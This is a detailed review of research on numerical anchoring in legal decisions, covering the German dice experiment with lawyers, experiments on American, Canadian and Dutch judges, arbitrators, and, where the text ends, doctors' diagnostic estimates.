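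Proposing $50,000 did not make jurors more likely to find the defendant liable, so the lawyers' main fear appears to be misplaced. But none of the three responses effectively countered the $5 million demand. This is compatible with the manslaughter experiment, where the defence's number had at least as much influence as the prosecutor's, as simple averaging shows. The average of $5 million and $50,000 is about $2.5 million, ten times the plaintiff's smaller demand of $250,000. A counter-anchor could therefore halve the effect of an extreme demand and still leave a very large award.

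Prison sentences also have a legal maximum, and law students know roughly what is normal. Pain and suffering have no price, so a juror has little besides the lawyers' figures to base an award on.

*Anchors Away* (2026), an ALFA International seminar handout for defence lawyers, gives a more optimistic account. According to the handout, Campbell and colleagues found that a counter-anchor reduced awards by 43 per cent compared with ignoring the claimant's figure, and by 76 per cent compared with attacking it. These percentages fit badly with the researchers' conclusion that nothing worked well against the high demand, and they may apply only to the $250,000 demand, where the responses did differ in effectiveness. If the percentages are correct, awards after an attack were more than twice those after no response. An attack repeats the claimant's number and draws attention to it without giving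 jurors another one to use.

The same handout lists two older experiments with conflicting results. Ellis (2002) found that a defence figure reduced awards, while Decker (2006) found no effect on either liability or damages. Bystranowski and colleagues consider the value of counter-anchors unsettled, and pooling the legal experiments gives a better estimate of it than picking one. The same uncertainty affects AI debate, where the opposing debater would naturally respond to a misleading number by rebutting it.

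### Evidence from real courts

Experiments cannot show whether demands sway trial judges who have sat through a whole trial and will send a real person to prison, so researchers have turned to court files. Englich reports that Martin and Alonso (1997) and her own team (2005) found that trial judges gave heavy weight to the prosecution's requests. Bystranowski and colleagues list Fariña and colleagues (2003) and Kim and Chae (2017) among the studies of actual rulings that support anchoring. Imhoff and Nickolaus found in an experiment that both the prosecution's and the defence's requests were related to the final sentence, and they report that Schünemann (1988) found the same in court records.

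All of these studies have the same problem. When a crime is worse, prosecutors ask for more and trial judges give longer sentences, so demands and sentences would rise together even if judges ignored the demands.

Sentences can rise with prosecutors' demands even when the demands have no influence on the judge. Suppose three crimes deserve 12, 24 and 36 months, and the trial judge imposes exactly those sentences regardless of the demand. The prosecutor knows the court well, predicts each sentence correctly and asks for a third more, so the demands are 16, 32 and 48 months. Between the first crime and the third, the sentence rises by 24 months and the demand by 32. A researcher who assumed that the demands influenced the sentences would calculate an anchoring index of 0.75, although the true index is 0.

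Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing cases with the same charge and similar criminal records. But the prosecutor and the trial judge both know things that the file may not record well, such as how badly the victim suffered or how convincing a witness was. If such a detail affects both the demand and the sentence, its effect will look like anchoring.

Engel and Glöckner (2014), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, assigned people the role of prosecutor or defence lawyer and later asked them to predict the court's ruling. Their role biased their predictions, even though they had stopped playing it and expected a substantial payment for accuracy. This suggests that real demands are biased forecasts, but it doesn't solve the problem with court files, because demands will still track sentences closely if every prosecutor overestimates by a similar amount.

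It also makes it harder to tell whether following a demand is a mistake. A trial judge who knows that prosecutors typically ask for a third too much can correct for the excess and still learn something from the demand. Imhoff and Nickolaus add that trial judges may regard both lawyers as fellow experts, treat the prosecutor's demand as an upper limit, and move towards the defence's to reach a sentence that both sides can accept. Each of these would make sentences follow demands without any error in the trial judge's reasoning.

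Some other evidence from real courts is even harder to interpret as anchoring. Imhoff and Nickolaus cite a study of a Californian felony court by Ebbesen and Konečni (1981), in which the probation officer's recommendation strongly influenced sentences. The recommendation was the first information the trial judge received, which would fit the first number having more influence, but it is also useful evidence. Englich cites research by Dhami (2003) showing that bail decisions depended on whether the prosecution opposed bail. Opposition to bail is not a number, so trial judges there may simply have deferred to the prosecutor.

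A stronger test would use cases assigned to harsh or lenient prosecutors by chance, for example by rota. The crimes would then be equally serious on average, so a persistent difference in sentences would have to come from the prosecutors. Even then, harsh prosecutors might argue better as well as ask for longer sentences, so researchers would still need to separate the effect of the demand from the effect of the argument.

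Real juries are a partial exception to the laboratory pattern. Diamond and colleagues (2011), in *Damage Anchors on Real Juries*, studied civil trials and concluded that claimants' extreme demands, even those with no basis in quantitative evidence, may not have much undue influence. Real jurors hear more evidence than mock jurors and have to defend their figures to one another. The usual confound would make demands look more influential than they are, so a weak effect is more persuasive here than a strong one would be. But if claimants' lawyers make ungrounded demands mainly when their evidence of harm is thin, the weakness of those cases could hide some of the demands' influence.

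## The dice study of German lawyers

Researchers cannot tell from court files how far prosecutors' demands influence sentences, because a more serious crime raises both. A demand set by throwing dice avoids this problem because it is unrelated to the seriousness of the crime, so a judge has no reason to move towards it. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack ran this experiment on German lawyers and published it with three others in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006). Later accounts often misidentify the participants.

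### Numbers from a journalist, a random process and loaded dice

Another experiment used the rape case from the team's earlier work. A journalist asked some of the legal professionals whether the sentence would be higher or lower than one year, and asked others whether it would be higher or lower than three years. Englich reports that those asked about three years gave longer sentences, although a journalist's question should have no bearing on sentencing.

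The number had a little value, since a reporter who covers a court may know what sentences it usually imposes. But anyone who has just read the whole file should learn very little from the number. This is also one of the few settings in which a comparative question arises naturally, because journalists do ask them.

The random-demand experiment used a different case, about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. The participants were practising trial judges and prosecutors at an educational conference, averaging 13 years' professional experience. They read the case and the relevant passages of the penal code, then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation. The instructions stated that the number was randomly generated and reflected no legal expertise. Participants marked the demand as too low, too high or just right, then chose a sentence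 as the trial judge. Their sentences ranged from acquittal to 12 months on probation, and those who had seen the nine-month demand gave higher sentences.

Some of these lawyers may not have believed the instructions, so the team had participants in the dice experiment produce the demand themselves. Junior lawyers with their first practical experience of criminal cases rolled dice and wrote the result on their questionnaire as the prosecutor's demand. The researchers had loaded the dice to give either three or nine. The lawyers then compared the demand with the right sentence and chose a sentence, as in the random-demand experiment. Their sentences ranged from one month to 12 months on probation and were again higher after a nine.

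Bystranowski and colleagues later worked out the effect sizes for their meta-analysis. They give the margins of error on another scale, and the last column converts these to d:

| Source of the number | Participants | Numbers | Sample | Cohen's d | 95 per cent interval for d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist's question | Legal professionals | 1 or 3 years | 42 | 0.83 | 0.1 to 1.5 |
| Demand described as random | Experienced trial judges and prosecutors | 3 or 9 months | 39 | 0.71 | 0.0 to 1.4 |
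| Demand rolled with dice | Junior lawyers | 3 or 9 months | 52 | 0.80 | 0.2 to 1.4 |

*Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?*, an article on the website of the consultancy The Decision Lab, reproduces a chart of the average sentences in the dice experiment. They are about 5 months after a low roll (3) and about 8 months after a high one (9). The chart's label gives years, but the unit must be months, since nobody gave more than 12 months. The anchoring index is therefore about (8 − 5) / (9 − 3) = 0.5, or between 0.33 and 0.67 if each average is off by up to half a month.

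That is higher than the index of 0.36 for the demands of 12 and 34 months in the rape case, which resembled a prosecutor's. It would be odd if dice influenced lawyers more than prosecutors do. The small samples or the choice of anchors may explain the difference. Three and nine months are both believable sentences for a persistent shoplifter, and less extreme anchors tend to give a higher index.

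### Who rolled the dice

Junior lawyers rolled the dice. The experienced trial judges and prosecutors took part in the random-demand experiment, where they only read that the number was random. The Decision Lab wrongly describes the people who rolled the dice as judges, and *The debiasing paradox*, a 2026 scholarly article on Chinese and American courts, wrongly reports that the dice roll shifted judges' sentences.

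The error is easy to make from the original reports. All the participants played a trial judge, so Englich refers to "the judges' sentencing decisions" even when describing the dice experiment. The abstract of *Playing dice with criminal sentences* also introduces the participants as experienced legal professionals before it mentions the dice.

The mistake matters because people think the dice study tested experienced judges who could see that the number was random, and neither experiment did. The trial judges were experienced but were only told that the number was random, while the junior lawyers could see that it was random but had little experience. Someone who thinks the trial judges believed the instructions can still conclude that experienced judges follow numbers they know to be meaningless, but that conclusion rests on 39 people and an interval that only just excludes zero.

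Englich, Mussweiler and Strack conclude that expertise and experience did not reduce the effect. The effect sizes were similar, with d = 0.71 for the experienced group and 0.80 for the junior lawyers. But the margin of error on the difference is about 0.86 either way, so experience could have halved the effect without the study detecting it. Reliably distinguishing an effect of 0.8 from one of 0.4 would take about 800 lawyers.

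### What the lawyers thought of the number

After choosing a sentence, the junior lawyers answered a yes/no question about whether the demand they had rolled was relevant to it. Of the 52 lawyers, 41 (79 per cent) said it was not.

The remaining 11 lawyers cannot explain the result by themselves. If they had adopted the number they rolled as the sentence, while the other 41 ignored it, the averages would differ by 11/52 × 6 ≈ 1.3 months, assuming the 11 were spread evenly between the high-roll and low-roll groups. That is less than half of the three-month gap in the chart. To make up the rest, the average sentences from lawyers who called the number irrelevant must have differed by about 2.2 months depending on what they rolled.

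The lawyers answered the question after choosing a sentence, which makes their answers harder to interpret. Englich suggests that some of the 21 per cent said yes because they realised that the number had influenced them, not because they thought dice a proper guide to sentencing. That is plausible, but the timing could also have led others to say no insincerely, since a lawyer who has just rolled a nine and imposed eight months has a motive to deny that the dice had any influence. Asking beforehand would have given a better measure of what the lawyers believed, but it would also have put them on their guard.

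A more awkward possibility is that some participants were playing along with the story. The dice were random, but the questionnaire called the result the prosecutor's demand, and participants had to write it down as such and then act as the trial judge. A lawyer who took the story seriously might have asked how a court would respond to a prosecutor who wanted nine months. Within the story, the number would then be informative, even though everybody knew where it had come from, and moving towards it would be part of playing the role rather than an error of judgment. The researchers could have avoided this by having participants roll a number with no role in the trial, such as a case number.

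The journalist experiment is less open to this objection, because a journalist has no say in the proceedings even in the scenario. Its effect was about the same size.

### A heckler in the courtroom

In a study Englich published in 2005, the number came from a spectator. She used the rape case again and told some participants that a heckler had called "Give him five years in jail!" and others that he had called "Set him free!" The participants were judicial trainees, law graduates who had not yet finished their practical training. An angry spectator knows nothing about sentencing, and a court is supposed to disregard such outbursts.

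Bystranowski and colleagues list two results from this study. The heckler had a large effect among 90 participants (d = 0.92) and a small one among 84 others (d = 0.16), with a margin of error that includes zero. Imhoff and Nickolaus report that the effect could disappear if participants did not have to evaluate the heckler's number, so the two results probably differed in whether participants did this.

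A comparative question may make people think about a number they would otherwise disregard. If so, the heckler study is the best available test of a weakness in the 2006 experiments, all of which had participants compare the number with the right sentence before choosing one. The heckler's effect was 0.76 smaller in one version than in the other, with a margin of error of about 0.6, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

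The dice experiment is good evidence that lawyers move towards an arbitrary number when they have to consider it as a possible sentence, but much weaker evidence that they do so when they merely overhear a number or notice it in a file. The version of the heckler study that found a small effect seems closer to an ordinary trial, though with 84 participants it can't exclude a moderate effect (up to about 0.6).

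Trial judges sometimes compare a number with the right sentence without being asked to. A judge who has written down the prosecutor's demand may well ask whether it is too high, but would have far less reason to do that with a number shouted by a heckler.

### Relevant and irrelevant demands

Englich's early experiments suggested that a number's relevance made little difference, but *When Relevance Matters* (Gloeckner and Englich, 2015) qualified that view. Its two sentencing studies compared relevant demands with irrelevant ones. High demands moved sentences more when they were relevant. For low demands, which only the second study included, relevance made no reliable difference.

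Imhoff and Nickolaus summarise this work as showing no effect of clearly irrelevant demands, but that seems too strong. In the later study, Bystranowski and colleagues calculate d = 0.74 between high and low irrelevant demands and d = 1.49 between high and low relevant ones, each from 44 participants. The irrelevant demands should have had no effect, but their effect was still large, about half that of the relevant ones.

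Even the difference between 0.74 and 1.49 is uncertain, because its margin of error is about 0.9. Some other figures in the meta-analysis also fit badly with what Gloeckner and Englich report. In the earlier study, which compared each demand with no demand, the irrelevant demand had an effect of 0.69 and the relevant ones 0.66 and 0.54, so relevance appears to have added nothing. For the later study, the meta-analysis shows relevance strengthening the effect of the low demand and weakening that of the high one, which is the opposite of the published summary. Someone may have swapped the labels for high and low, since reversing them would make the later study agree, but that would not fix the mismatch in the earlier one.

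It is still reasonable to expect relevance to matter, because a relevant demand should shift judgments for good reason, in addition to the unjustified shift that even an irrelevant number causes. The dice experiment measures only the unjustified shift, if the participants were not just giving the answers they thought the experimenters wanted.

### Timing the arguments that come to mind

The remaining 2006 experiment examined why an arbitrary number would influence a lawyer. If selective accessibility is the reason, lawyers who have considered a high sentence for the shoplifter should think of incriminating arguments, such as her record, more easily.

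The team repeated the dice procedure but added a computer sorting task between the comparative question and the sentence. Each word in the task came from the shoplifting case and stood for an incriminating or exculpatory argument. Participants pressed a left or right key to sort the words as quickly and accurately as they could. Participants who had rolled a high demand sorted the incriminating words much faster than those who had rolled a low one.

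The team adapted the method from research on car prices. Mussweiler and Strack had asked some people whether the average new car cost more or less than 40,000 Deutschmarks, and others whether it cost more or less than 20,000. Participants then decided whether strings of letters were real words, and those who had considered the higher price recognised names such as Mercedes and BMW faster. Englich and her colleagues thought that sorting arguments by which side they favoured would suit lawyers better, because it requires people to evaluate what they read, as sentencing does.

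The result fits the theory, but it also fits other explanations. Thinking about a harsh sentence might make any word to do with guilt easier to process without changing which facts the lawyer uses. Or the lawyers who had rolled a nine might already have been leaning towards a longer sentence when the sorting began, and their faster responses would then be a result of that leaning, not its cause. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to control which arguments come to mind and see whether the sentences change.

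Research on selective accessibility outside the courts has produced mixed results. In *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, Bahník and Strack (2016) reported support for it, finding a weaker anchoring effect when the anchors brought overlapping information to mind. This is hard to explain if only the numbers matter. But in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019) found no evidence for it in five experiments, four using a test that is supposed to detect selective accessibility and one using a different method.

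Harris and colleagues tried to replicate *The use of category and exemplar knowledge* (Mussweiler and Strack, 2000), which is probably the source of the car-price experiment. If so, their failure to replicate it undermines the research that the lawyers' sorting task was modelled on, but not the sorting result itself, which came from people judging a case they had just read in detail.

These failures do not cast doubt on the anchoring effect itself. Harris and colleagues regard it as robust and question only one explanation of it. The lawyers in the dice experiment gave higher sentences after a nine, whatever the reason.

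But the explanation matters for predicting who is vulnerable and which remedies will work. Englich uses selective accessibility to explain why experience didn't help, since experts know more facts that could fit an anchor. If anchors work in some other way, that argument fails, and experience might help. Plous's suggested remedy, imagining reasons why a number might be wrong, should work best if the number influences people through the facts it brings to mind.

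### Numbers that nobody sees

Mussweiler and Englich went further than the dice study in *Subliminal anchoring* (2005) by showing people numbers too briefly to notice. Participants saw them while thinking about the average price of a mid-size car or Germany's mean annual temperature, and the paper reported that their estimates still moved towards the numbers. Englich cites this finding to argue that trial judges cannot correct for such influences, because they cannot detect them by looking inward. Reitsma-van Rooijen and Daamen reported a similar effect in another paper called *Subliminal anchoring* (2006), when people had to estimate probabilities quickly.

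Neither finding has held up. In *Evidence against subliminal anchoring*, Röseler, Schütz and colleagues (2021) closely repeated both experiments, with preregistered plans and samples large enough to detect the reported effects easily. Their repeat of Mussweiler and Englich's experiment showed no sign of anchoring, even after they removed outliers and accounted for whether participants had noticed the flickering on the screen. In their repeat of the probability experiment, the pattern was, if anything, the opposite of the original.

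The junior lawyers in the dice experiment rolled the number, wrote it down and compared it with the sentence they thought right, so the experiment did not depend on subliminal anchors. Röseler and colleagues undermine the idea that a number can influence a trial judge who never notices it. People may still fail to notice the influence of a number they did see.

The failed replications are also a mild reason for caution about the dice study, because Mussweiler and Englich worked on both that study and the research that failed to replicate. When one striking result from a team's small experiments of that period fails in a large replication, the others deserve less confidence until someone replicates them too.

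### How far to trust the result

The journalist, random-demand and dice experiments give an average d of about 0.78, with a margin of error of about 0.35. If the team ran no other experiments, chance is a poor explanation for all three results.

But it is slightly surprising that all three experiments succeeded, given how small they were. If the true effect were 0.8 each time, an experiment with 39 to 52 participants would have a 70 to 80 per cent chance of reaching statistical significance, and all three would succeed about 40 per cent of the time. If the true effect were 0.5, all three would succeed only about once in 20 attempts. So either the effect in these settings is large, or the team was lucky, or other experiments had different results and were not published. Bystranowski and colleagues found some evidence of possible publication bias in legal anchoring research as a whole, but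 that is weak evidence about any particular team.

All of this evidence on German lawyers comes from Englich and her collaborators, who used the same two cases repeatedly. This made their experiments comparable, but it also means that a quirk of either case would affect several results. For example, sentences for the shoplifter ranged from acquittal to 15 months across the team's studies, so lawyers evidently had little idea what she deserved. Dice might have much less effect on sentences for an offence with a well-established usual penalty.

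The cases were also hypothetical. Trial judges may think harder about real ones, but paying people for accuracy did little to reduce anchoring in the early experiments. Knowing the case better might help more, because anchors have more influence when people are uncertain.

In experiments on what people would pay for goods, quite a few participants believed that a supposedly random number was a clue to an item's value. According to Wikipedia's article on the anchoring effect, a few later studies avoided this by using plainly random numbers, from a spreadsheet's random-number button or a die roll, and found no anchoring effect. This is a reason to doubt that dice would influence lawyers in a larger study, although valuing goods for oneself and sentencing a stranger are different tasks.

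Searches of PubMed and the FLoRA Replication Atlas, an online register of repeated studies, find no direct replication of the dice experiment 20 years after its publication. About 130 junior lawyers would give a replication an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 standard deviations. It would be more useful to have experienced trial judges roll the dice, which no published experiment appears to have done, and to omit the comparative question for half of them. A proper test of whether that question is responsible for the effect would need several hundred judges, more than most courts could spare.

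## Trial judges and arbitrators given misleading figures

The German team tested a few dozen lawyers at a time. In the United States, the law professors Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski and the federal magistrate judge Andrew Wistrich have tested hundreds of sitting judges. Most of the anchors they used are figures that could come up in a real courtroom, including several that judges are legally required to ignore.

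The researchers' method has changed little since their first study in 2001. Judges at a training conference read a few short cases and write down what they would decide, before hearing a talk on the psychology of judging. The facts are the same for everyone, but some versions include an extra figure. The answers are anonymous, and any judge can withdraw theirs from the research. At some conferences nearly all the judges in the area took part, so the samples weren't limited to people interested in psychology.

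### A hopeless motion

*Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) describes the team's earliest experiment. Federal magistrate judges read about a person badly injured by a delivery truck and decided how much the company should pay. The company admitted liability, so only the amount was in dispute. Some of the judges first had to rule on the company's motion to dismiss the case, which argued that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court to hear this kind of dispute. Nearly all of them rejected the motion, which was hopeless given the injuries.

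The judges who had not seen the motion awarded an average of $1,249,000. Those who had ruled on it awarded an average of $882,000, 29 per cent less. (Above the Law, a legal news site, gives the group sizes as 66 and 50.) The anchoring index, measured against the group with no anchor, is (882 − 1,249) / (75 − 1,249) = 0.31. To rule on the motion, the judges had to decide whether the claim was worth more or less than $75,000, a comparative question that a court might really face.

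On its own, this result is weak evidence. The researchers accept that the judges may have taken the motion as a sign that the company thought the claim was small. Awards for pain also vary enormously between judges. When the team later gave much the same case to two other groups without any anchor, the groups' average awards were $808,000 and $1,396,000. Chance differences in who is in each group can therefore produce a larger gap than the $367,000 in the motion experiment.

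### A settlement demand that judges had to ignore

An American trial judge may meet both sides before a trial to help them settle. If the talks fail, the rules of evidence bar the court from using the offers and demands to decide what the claim is worth, so that people can negotiate freely. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) tested whether judges can follow this rule.

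The judges read about a 31-year-old schoolteacher who had lost his right arm when a truck hit him. In the story, they had held an unsuccessful settlement meeting and now had to set the damages without a jury. Some read that the teacher's lawyer had demanded $175,000 at the meeting, and others that he had demanded $10 million. Each of these groups had its own control group, which read no figure. The questionnaire reminded everyone that settlement talks are not admissible evidence. These are the awards, in thousands of dollars:

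| Demand at the settlement meeting | Judges | Average award | Median award | Middle half of awards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No figure | 47 | 1,396 | 600 | 366 to 1,500 |
| $175,000 | 53 | 612 | 500 | 250 to 750 |
| No figure | 37 | 808 | 700 | 325 to 1,000 |
| $10 million | 38 | 2,210 | 1,000 | 575 to 3,000 |

Both demands had a statistically significant effect (p < 0.005 for the low one and p < 0.001 for the high one, where p is the probability of a gap this large if the demand made no difference). A few very large awards dominate the averages, which therefore overstate the effects on a typical judge. Using medians, the index is 0.24 for the low demand and 0.03 for the high one. The high demand of $10 million was about 14 times what the typical judge would have awarded without it, and extreme anchors usually produce a low index. With the high demand, the top quarter of awards still started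 at $3 million instead of $1 million.

A settlement demand is also good evidence of a claim's value, especially when it is low, since a claimant gains little by understating a loss. A judge who moved towards $175,000 may have been reasoning sensibly about the injury while breaking the rule against considering the demand. The experiment is better evidence that judges cannot ignore forbidden information than that they misjudge how informative it is.

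People seem to ignore information more easily when they think it worthless than when a rule merely forbids them to use it. Wistrich and his colleagues describe a mock murder trial in which students read about a secretly recorded phone call. When the call was admissible, 79 per cent of them convicted. That fell to 55 per cent when the judge excluded the recording because the police had no warrant, and to 24 per cent when he excluded it because nobody could make out the words. Among students who never heard of the call, 24 per cent also convicted. Courts exclude settlement demands to protect negotiations, not because the figures are unreliable, so judges may find them as hard to ignore as the recording made without a warrant.

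The team found the same effect in bankruptcy judges, who had to set a new interest rate on a truck driver's loan. The Supreme Court had recently said that the original rate was irrelevant, and the researchers reminded the judges of this. Judges who learned that the original rate was 21 per cent still set a higher rate than those who did not. Here too the figure may have been informative, because lenders charge risky borrowers more.

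### Sentencing in months or in years

The 2015 article reports four new studies with more than six hundred trial judges in the United States, Canada and the Netherlands. In one study, which used no anchor, 135 judges at a conference in Denver sentenced a man who had pleaded guilty to voluntary manslaughter. He had stabbed a fellow bar customer who claimed to have slept with his fiancée. Half the judges had to give the sentence in years and half in months.

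The 71 judges who answered in years gave an average sentence of 9.7 years, and the 60 who answered in months gave an average of 66 months, or 5.5 years (p < 0.001). The median sentences were 9 years and 5 years, respectively. Only 13 of the judges who answered in months gave more than 9 years (108 months).

This fits scale distortion, the explanation of anchoring that Rachlinski and colleagues prefer. Sixty sounds like a lot, so a judge who reaches 60 months may feel the sentence is already severe.

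The unit could also have hinted at how serious the crime was, since some states, including New York, sentence minor crimes in months and serious ones in years. The researchers doubt that this explains the result, because the whole range of sentences shifted and every judge knows that manslaughter is serious. They also suspect that judges get used to whichever unit they work with, which would make the effect weaker in their own courts. Comparing judges who normally use months with those who normally use years would have tested this.

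### Damage caps that raise awards

Many legislatures and some courts cap damages for pain and suffering to prevent enormous awards. But judges also have the cap in mind when they value much smaller claims. In 1978, the Supreme Court of Canada set a cap of $100,000 that rises with inflation. Trial judges there know that the cap exists but probably don't know its exact current amount.

The researchers gave 115 Canadian trial judges the case of a software programmer who still had a stiff neck, headaches and a numb hand four years after a van hit him. The case was worth far less than the cap. Half the judges also read a reminder of the current cap, which ranged from $332,236 to $367,160 depending on the year of the conference. The median award was $85,000 with the reminder and $57,500 without it (p = 0.01).

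The source of the reminder varied from year to year, and most of the effect came from the year in which the defendant mentioned the cap:

| Who mentioned the cap | Median award without the reminder | Median award with it |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant (2010) | $45,000 | $100,000 |
| Claimant (2011) | $87,500 | $97,500 |
| Nobody in particular (2013) | $55,000 | $60,000 |

Rachlinski and colleagues suggest that judges may have taken the defendant's reminder as a sign that he feared a large award. But judges awarded almost the same amount whether the reminder came from the defendant or the claimant. The difference is mainly in the control groups, which read the same case every year and contained only 14 to 19 judges each. The 2011 judges may have been more generous in general, or that year's control group may have been generous by chance.

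The result was clearer in New York State, where 65 newly elected trial judges read the same sort of case. Some of them also read that the law limited the award to $750,000, which raised the median award from $100,000 to $250,000 (p < 0.005), an index of 0.23. No judge in either group awarded more than $750,000, so the cap did not lower any awards.

Some American laws forbid telling the jury about a damages cap, partly because the figure could act as an anchor. This doesn't help when a judge sets the damages, because judges have to know the law.

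### The previous defendant's sentence

In another study, judges sentenced two unrelated defendants on the same imaginary morning, one for manslaughter and one for a much less serious crime. Half of the judges sentenced the manslaughter defendant first. One person's sentence has no bearing on what an unrelated defendant deserves for a different crime, so this is one of the team's cleanest tests of an irrelevant anchor. The anchor is also the judge's own earlier sentence, so nobody else has to introduce it.

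The researchers ran the study with new American military judges, judges in Arizona and judges in the Netherlands. The lesser crime was a threat with an unloaded gun for the military judges and an assault in the victim's home for the others. These are the average sentences in years, with the Dutch figures including suspended sentences:

| Judges | Crime | Lesser crime first | Manslaughter first | p |
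|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military (about 75) | Threat | 1.15 | 1.61 | 0.01 |
| | Manslaughter | 6.65 | 8.52 | 0.02 |
| Arizona (39) | Assault | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| | Manslaughter | 9.06 | 9.12 | 0.91 |
| Dutch (62) | Assault | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.0004 |
| | Manslaughter | 5.79 | 6.46 | 0.31 |

All three groups punished the lesser crime more severely after sentencing a killer. The shifts are small compared with the manslaughter sentences (an index of 0.03 to 0.10) but matter to the defendant. The Dutch judges' average sentence for the assault rose from under two months to about nine, although most of the increase was in suspended sentences.

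The researchers had thought the effect might go the other way, because an assault can look trivial next to a killing, but they found no sign of that. They also cannot explain why only the military judges gave shorter sentences for manslaughter when they considered the lesser crime first. They suggest judges may feel freer to lengthen a short sentence than to cut a long one.

### An award on television, and an attempt to reduce the bias

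The team's anchor in two studies was an award that a claimant had seen on television. In 2009, they gave a discrimination case to administrative law judges, who decide disputes within government agencies. A secretary's new supervisor had called her racist names and sacked her when she complained. She testified that a similar claimant had won damages on a "court TV show", and half the judges also read the amount, $415,300. The median award was $50,000 among these judges and $6,250 among the others. Asking judges to explain their awards did not reduce the effect.

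In 2015 the researchers reused the idea to test a remedy, reasoning that if anchors distort a judge's sense of scale, a few sensible reference points might correct it. They gave 242 judges in Ohio the case of the schoolteacher who lost his arm. Depending on the version, the teacher testified that someone like him had won $150,000, $10 million or an unstated amount on television. The judges read that they had upheld an objection that the remark was irrelevant.

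Half of them then read that the case reminded them of an article about three awards that Ohio's appeal courts had upheld. One claimant had received $214,000 for a lost thumb, another $1,050,000 for an amputated leg and crippling back pain, and a third $11 million for paralysis and severe brain damage. In all, 226 judges gave an award. These are the results, in thousands of dollars:

| Award seen on television | Median, no examples | Median, with examples | Average, no examples | Average, with examples |
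|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 500 | 750 | 741 | 1,079 |
| No amount | 750 | 1,000 | 1,278 | 1,828 |
| $10 million | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,483 | 1,841 |

Among judges who saw no examples, the low anchor lowered the median award by $250,000 (p = 0.001) and the high anchor raised it by the same amount (p = 0.003). The effect of the high anchor is doubtful, however, because it was not statistically significant when the researchers compared all the awards by rank (p = 0.37).

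The examples seem to have helped a little when measured by medians. They removed the effect of the high anchor, which halved the gap between the low-anchor and high-anchor medians from $500,000 to $250,000. But judges like round numbers, so the medians jump from one round number to the next and can hide smaller changes. The gap between the averages was $742,000 without the examples and $762,000 with them, so by that measure the examples did not help.

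The examples also raised awards generally. Rachlinski and colleagues treat this as an unintended side effect, as if the examples had replaced one anchor with others, but it may have been an improvement. The example most similar to a lost arm was the lost leg, at $1,050,000, and judges who read the examples without a television figure gave a median award of $1 million. If they were following the most similar case, they were properly using an informative anchor, although three cases from a newspaper may not be typical.

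The average award for a given type of injury would be a better guide. In a passage that Palo Alto University quotes from their meta-analysis, Bystranowski and colleagues propose telling decision-makers this figure, and say that several prominent numbers in a case seem to limit anchoring. They also warn that the evidence on ways to reduce the bias is too limited to base policy on.

Other remedies keep the judge away from the number. A judge who has heard the settlement talks could leave the trial to a colleague. The federal judge Mark Bennett suggests studying the facts of a crime before looking at the sentencing guidelines, which would let a judge form a view before seeing the official figure. Neither would help with the previous defendant's sentence, which the judge already knows from having just imposed it. Strict sentencing guidelines and fixed scales of damages would limit the harm from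 any anchor, but they would also stop judges from taking account of unusual cases.

### Arbitrators

Arbitrators are private judges whom companies and governments appoint to settle disputes outside the courts. The parties often choose them for their knowledge of the business concerned, so they might be harder to mislead, but the evidence is contradictory. Franck and colleagues (2017) found a very large anchoring effect in one study of international arbitrators (d = 1.75) and small ones in another (d = 0.03 to 0.36). If the answers followed a bell curve, a d of 1.75 would put the average arbitrator in one group above about 96 per cent of those in the other, while a d of 0.03 is almost no effect.

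Arbitrators took part in both studies, so their profession can't explain why one effect was large and the others small. The difference probably comes from the cases, the figures, or whether the anchor was compared with a low one or with none. The trial judges' results also varied with the case. Sentencing another defendant first changed the punishment they gave for an assault, but usually not for manslaughter.

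### Would it happen in a real case?

Rachlinski and colleagues admit that most of the anchors in their earlier experiments could have been relevant to a judge's decision. They cite the German dice experiment as the only direct evidence that judges follow numbers with no possible relevance, but its participants were junior lawyers, so there was less evidence about judges than they thought. The study of two unrelated defendants provided some of the missing evidence.

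Rachlinski and Wistrich (2026), in *Anchoring's Absurd Influence on Judging*, have since tested a street address as an anchor on 563 judges from many jurisdictions, more than twice as many as in the Ohio study. It is hard to see what a judge could reasonably infer from an address, but they report that it influenced the judges' decisions. A sample that large can detect effects too small to matter much, so the study is stronger evidence that the influence exists than that it is large.

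The more serious doubt is whether a one-page case resembles a trial. The judges had only a few minutes, heard no argument from lawyers, had no earlier decisions to consult and knew that nobody would receive the money or serve the sentence. Wistrich and his colleagues accept that a judge in a real trial would know far more about the case, which might weaken the effect of any single number, but they add that busy judges often have to decide quickly too.

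The Ohio study partly answers the first two of these objections. The judges had already ruled the television award irrelevant, which is about as much as an opposing lawyer could ask for, and the low figure still reduced their awards. Half of them also had earlier decisions to compare, which changed the size of the awards more clearly than it reduced the bias. But the comparison came from a paragraph about a newspaper article, which is a poor substitute for a lawyer explaining similar cases in detail.

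Real sentences in Maryland are a better test of whether the stakes matter. Courts there use a form to work out a recommended sentence, and the people who fill it in sometimes make mistakes. Rachlinski and colleagues cite a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), who found that the mistaken recommendations influenced the prison sentences that judges imposed. A slip in the calculation should have little to do with how serious the crime was, so the study largely avoids the usual problem with court records. The judges had good reason to trust an official form, so following it was not the same error as following a street address.

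## Doctors, auditors, car experts and financial professionals

A trial judge's decision is often a number, so an anchor that shifts the number changes what happens to the defendant. Doctors also estimate numbers, such as the chance that a patient has a disease, but an anchor could distort that estimate without changing the treatment, which is what matters to the patient.

### Doctors' estimates and doctors' choices

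For *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) posted questionnaires to 461 family doctors in Iowa, and 191 replied. The doctors read about a 32-year-old woman with a cough, chest pain, a slight fever and a fast heartbeat. She might have had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can kill and is hard to diagnose, and the researchers included signs for and against it. Some doctors first said whether the chance of an embolism was more or less than 1 per cent, and others whether it was more or less than 90 per cent. All of them then estimated the chance and ticked what they would do next.

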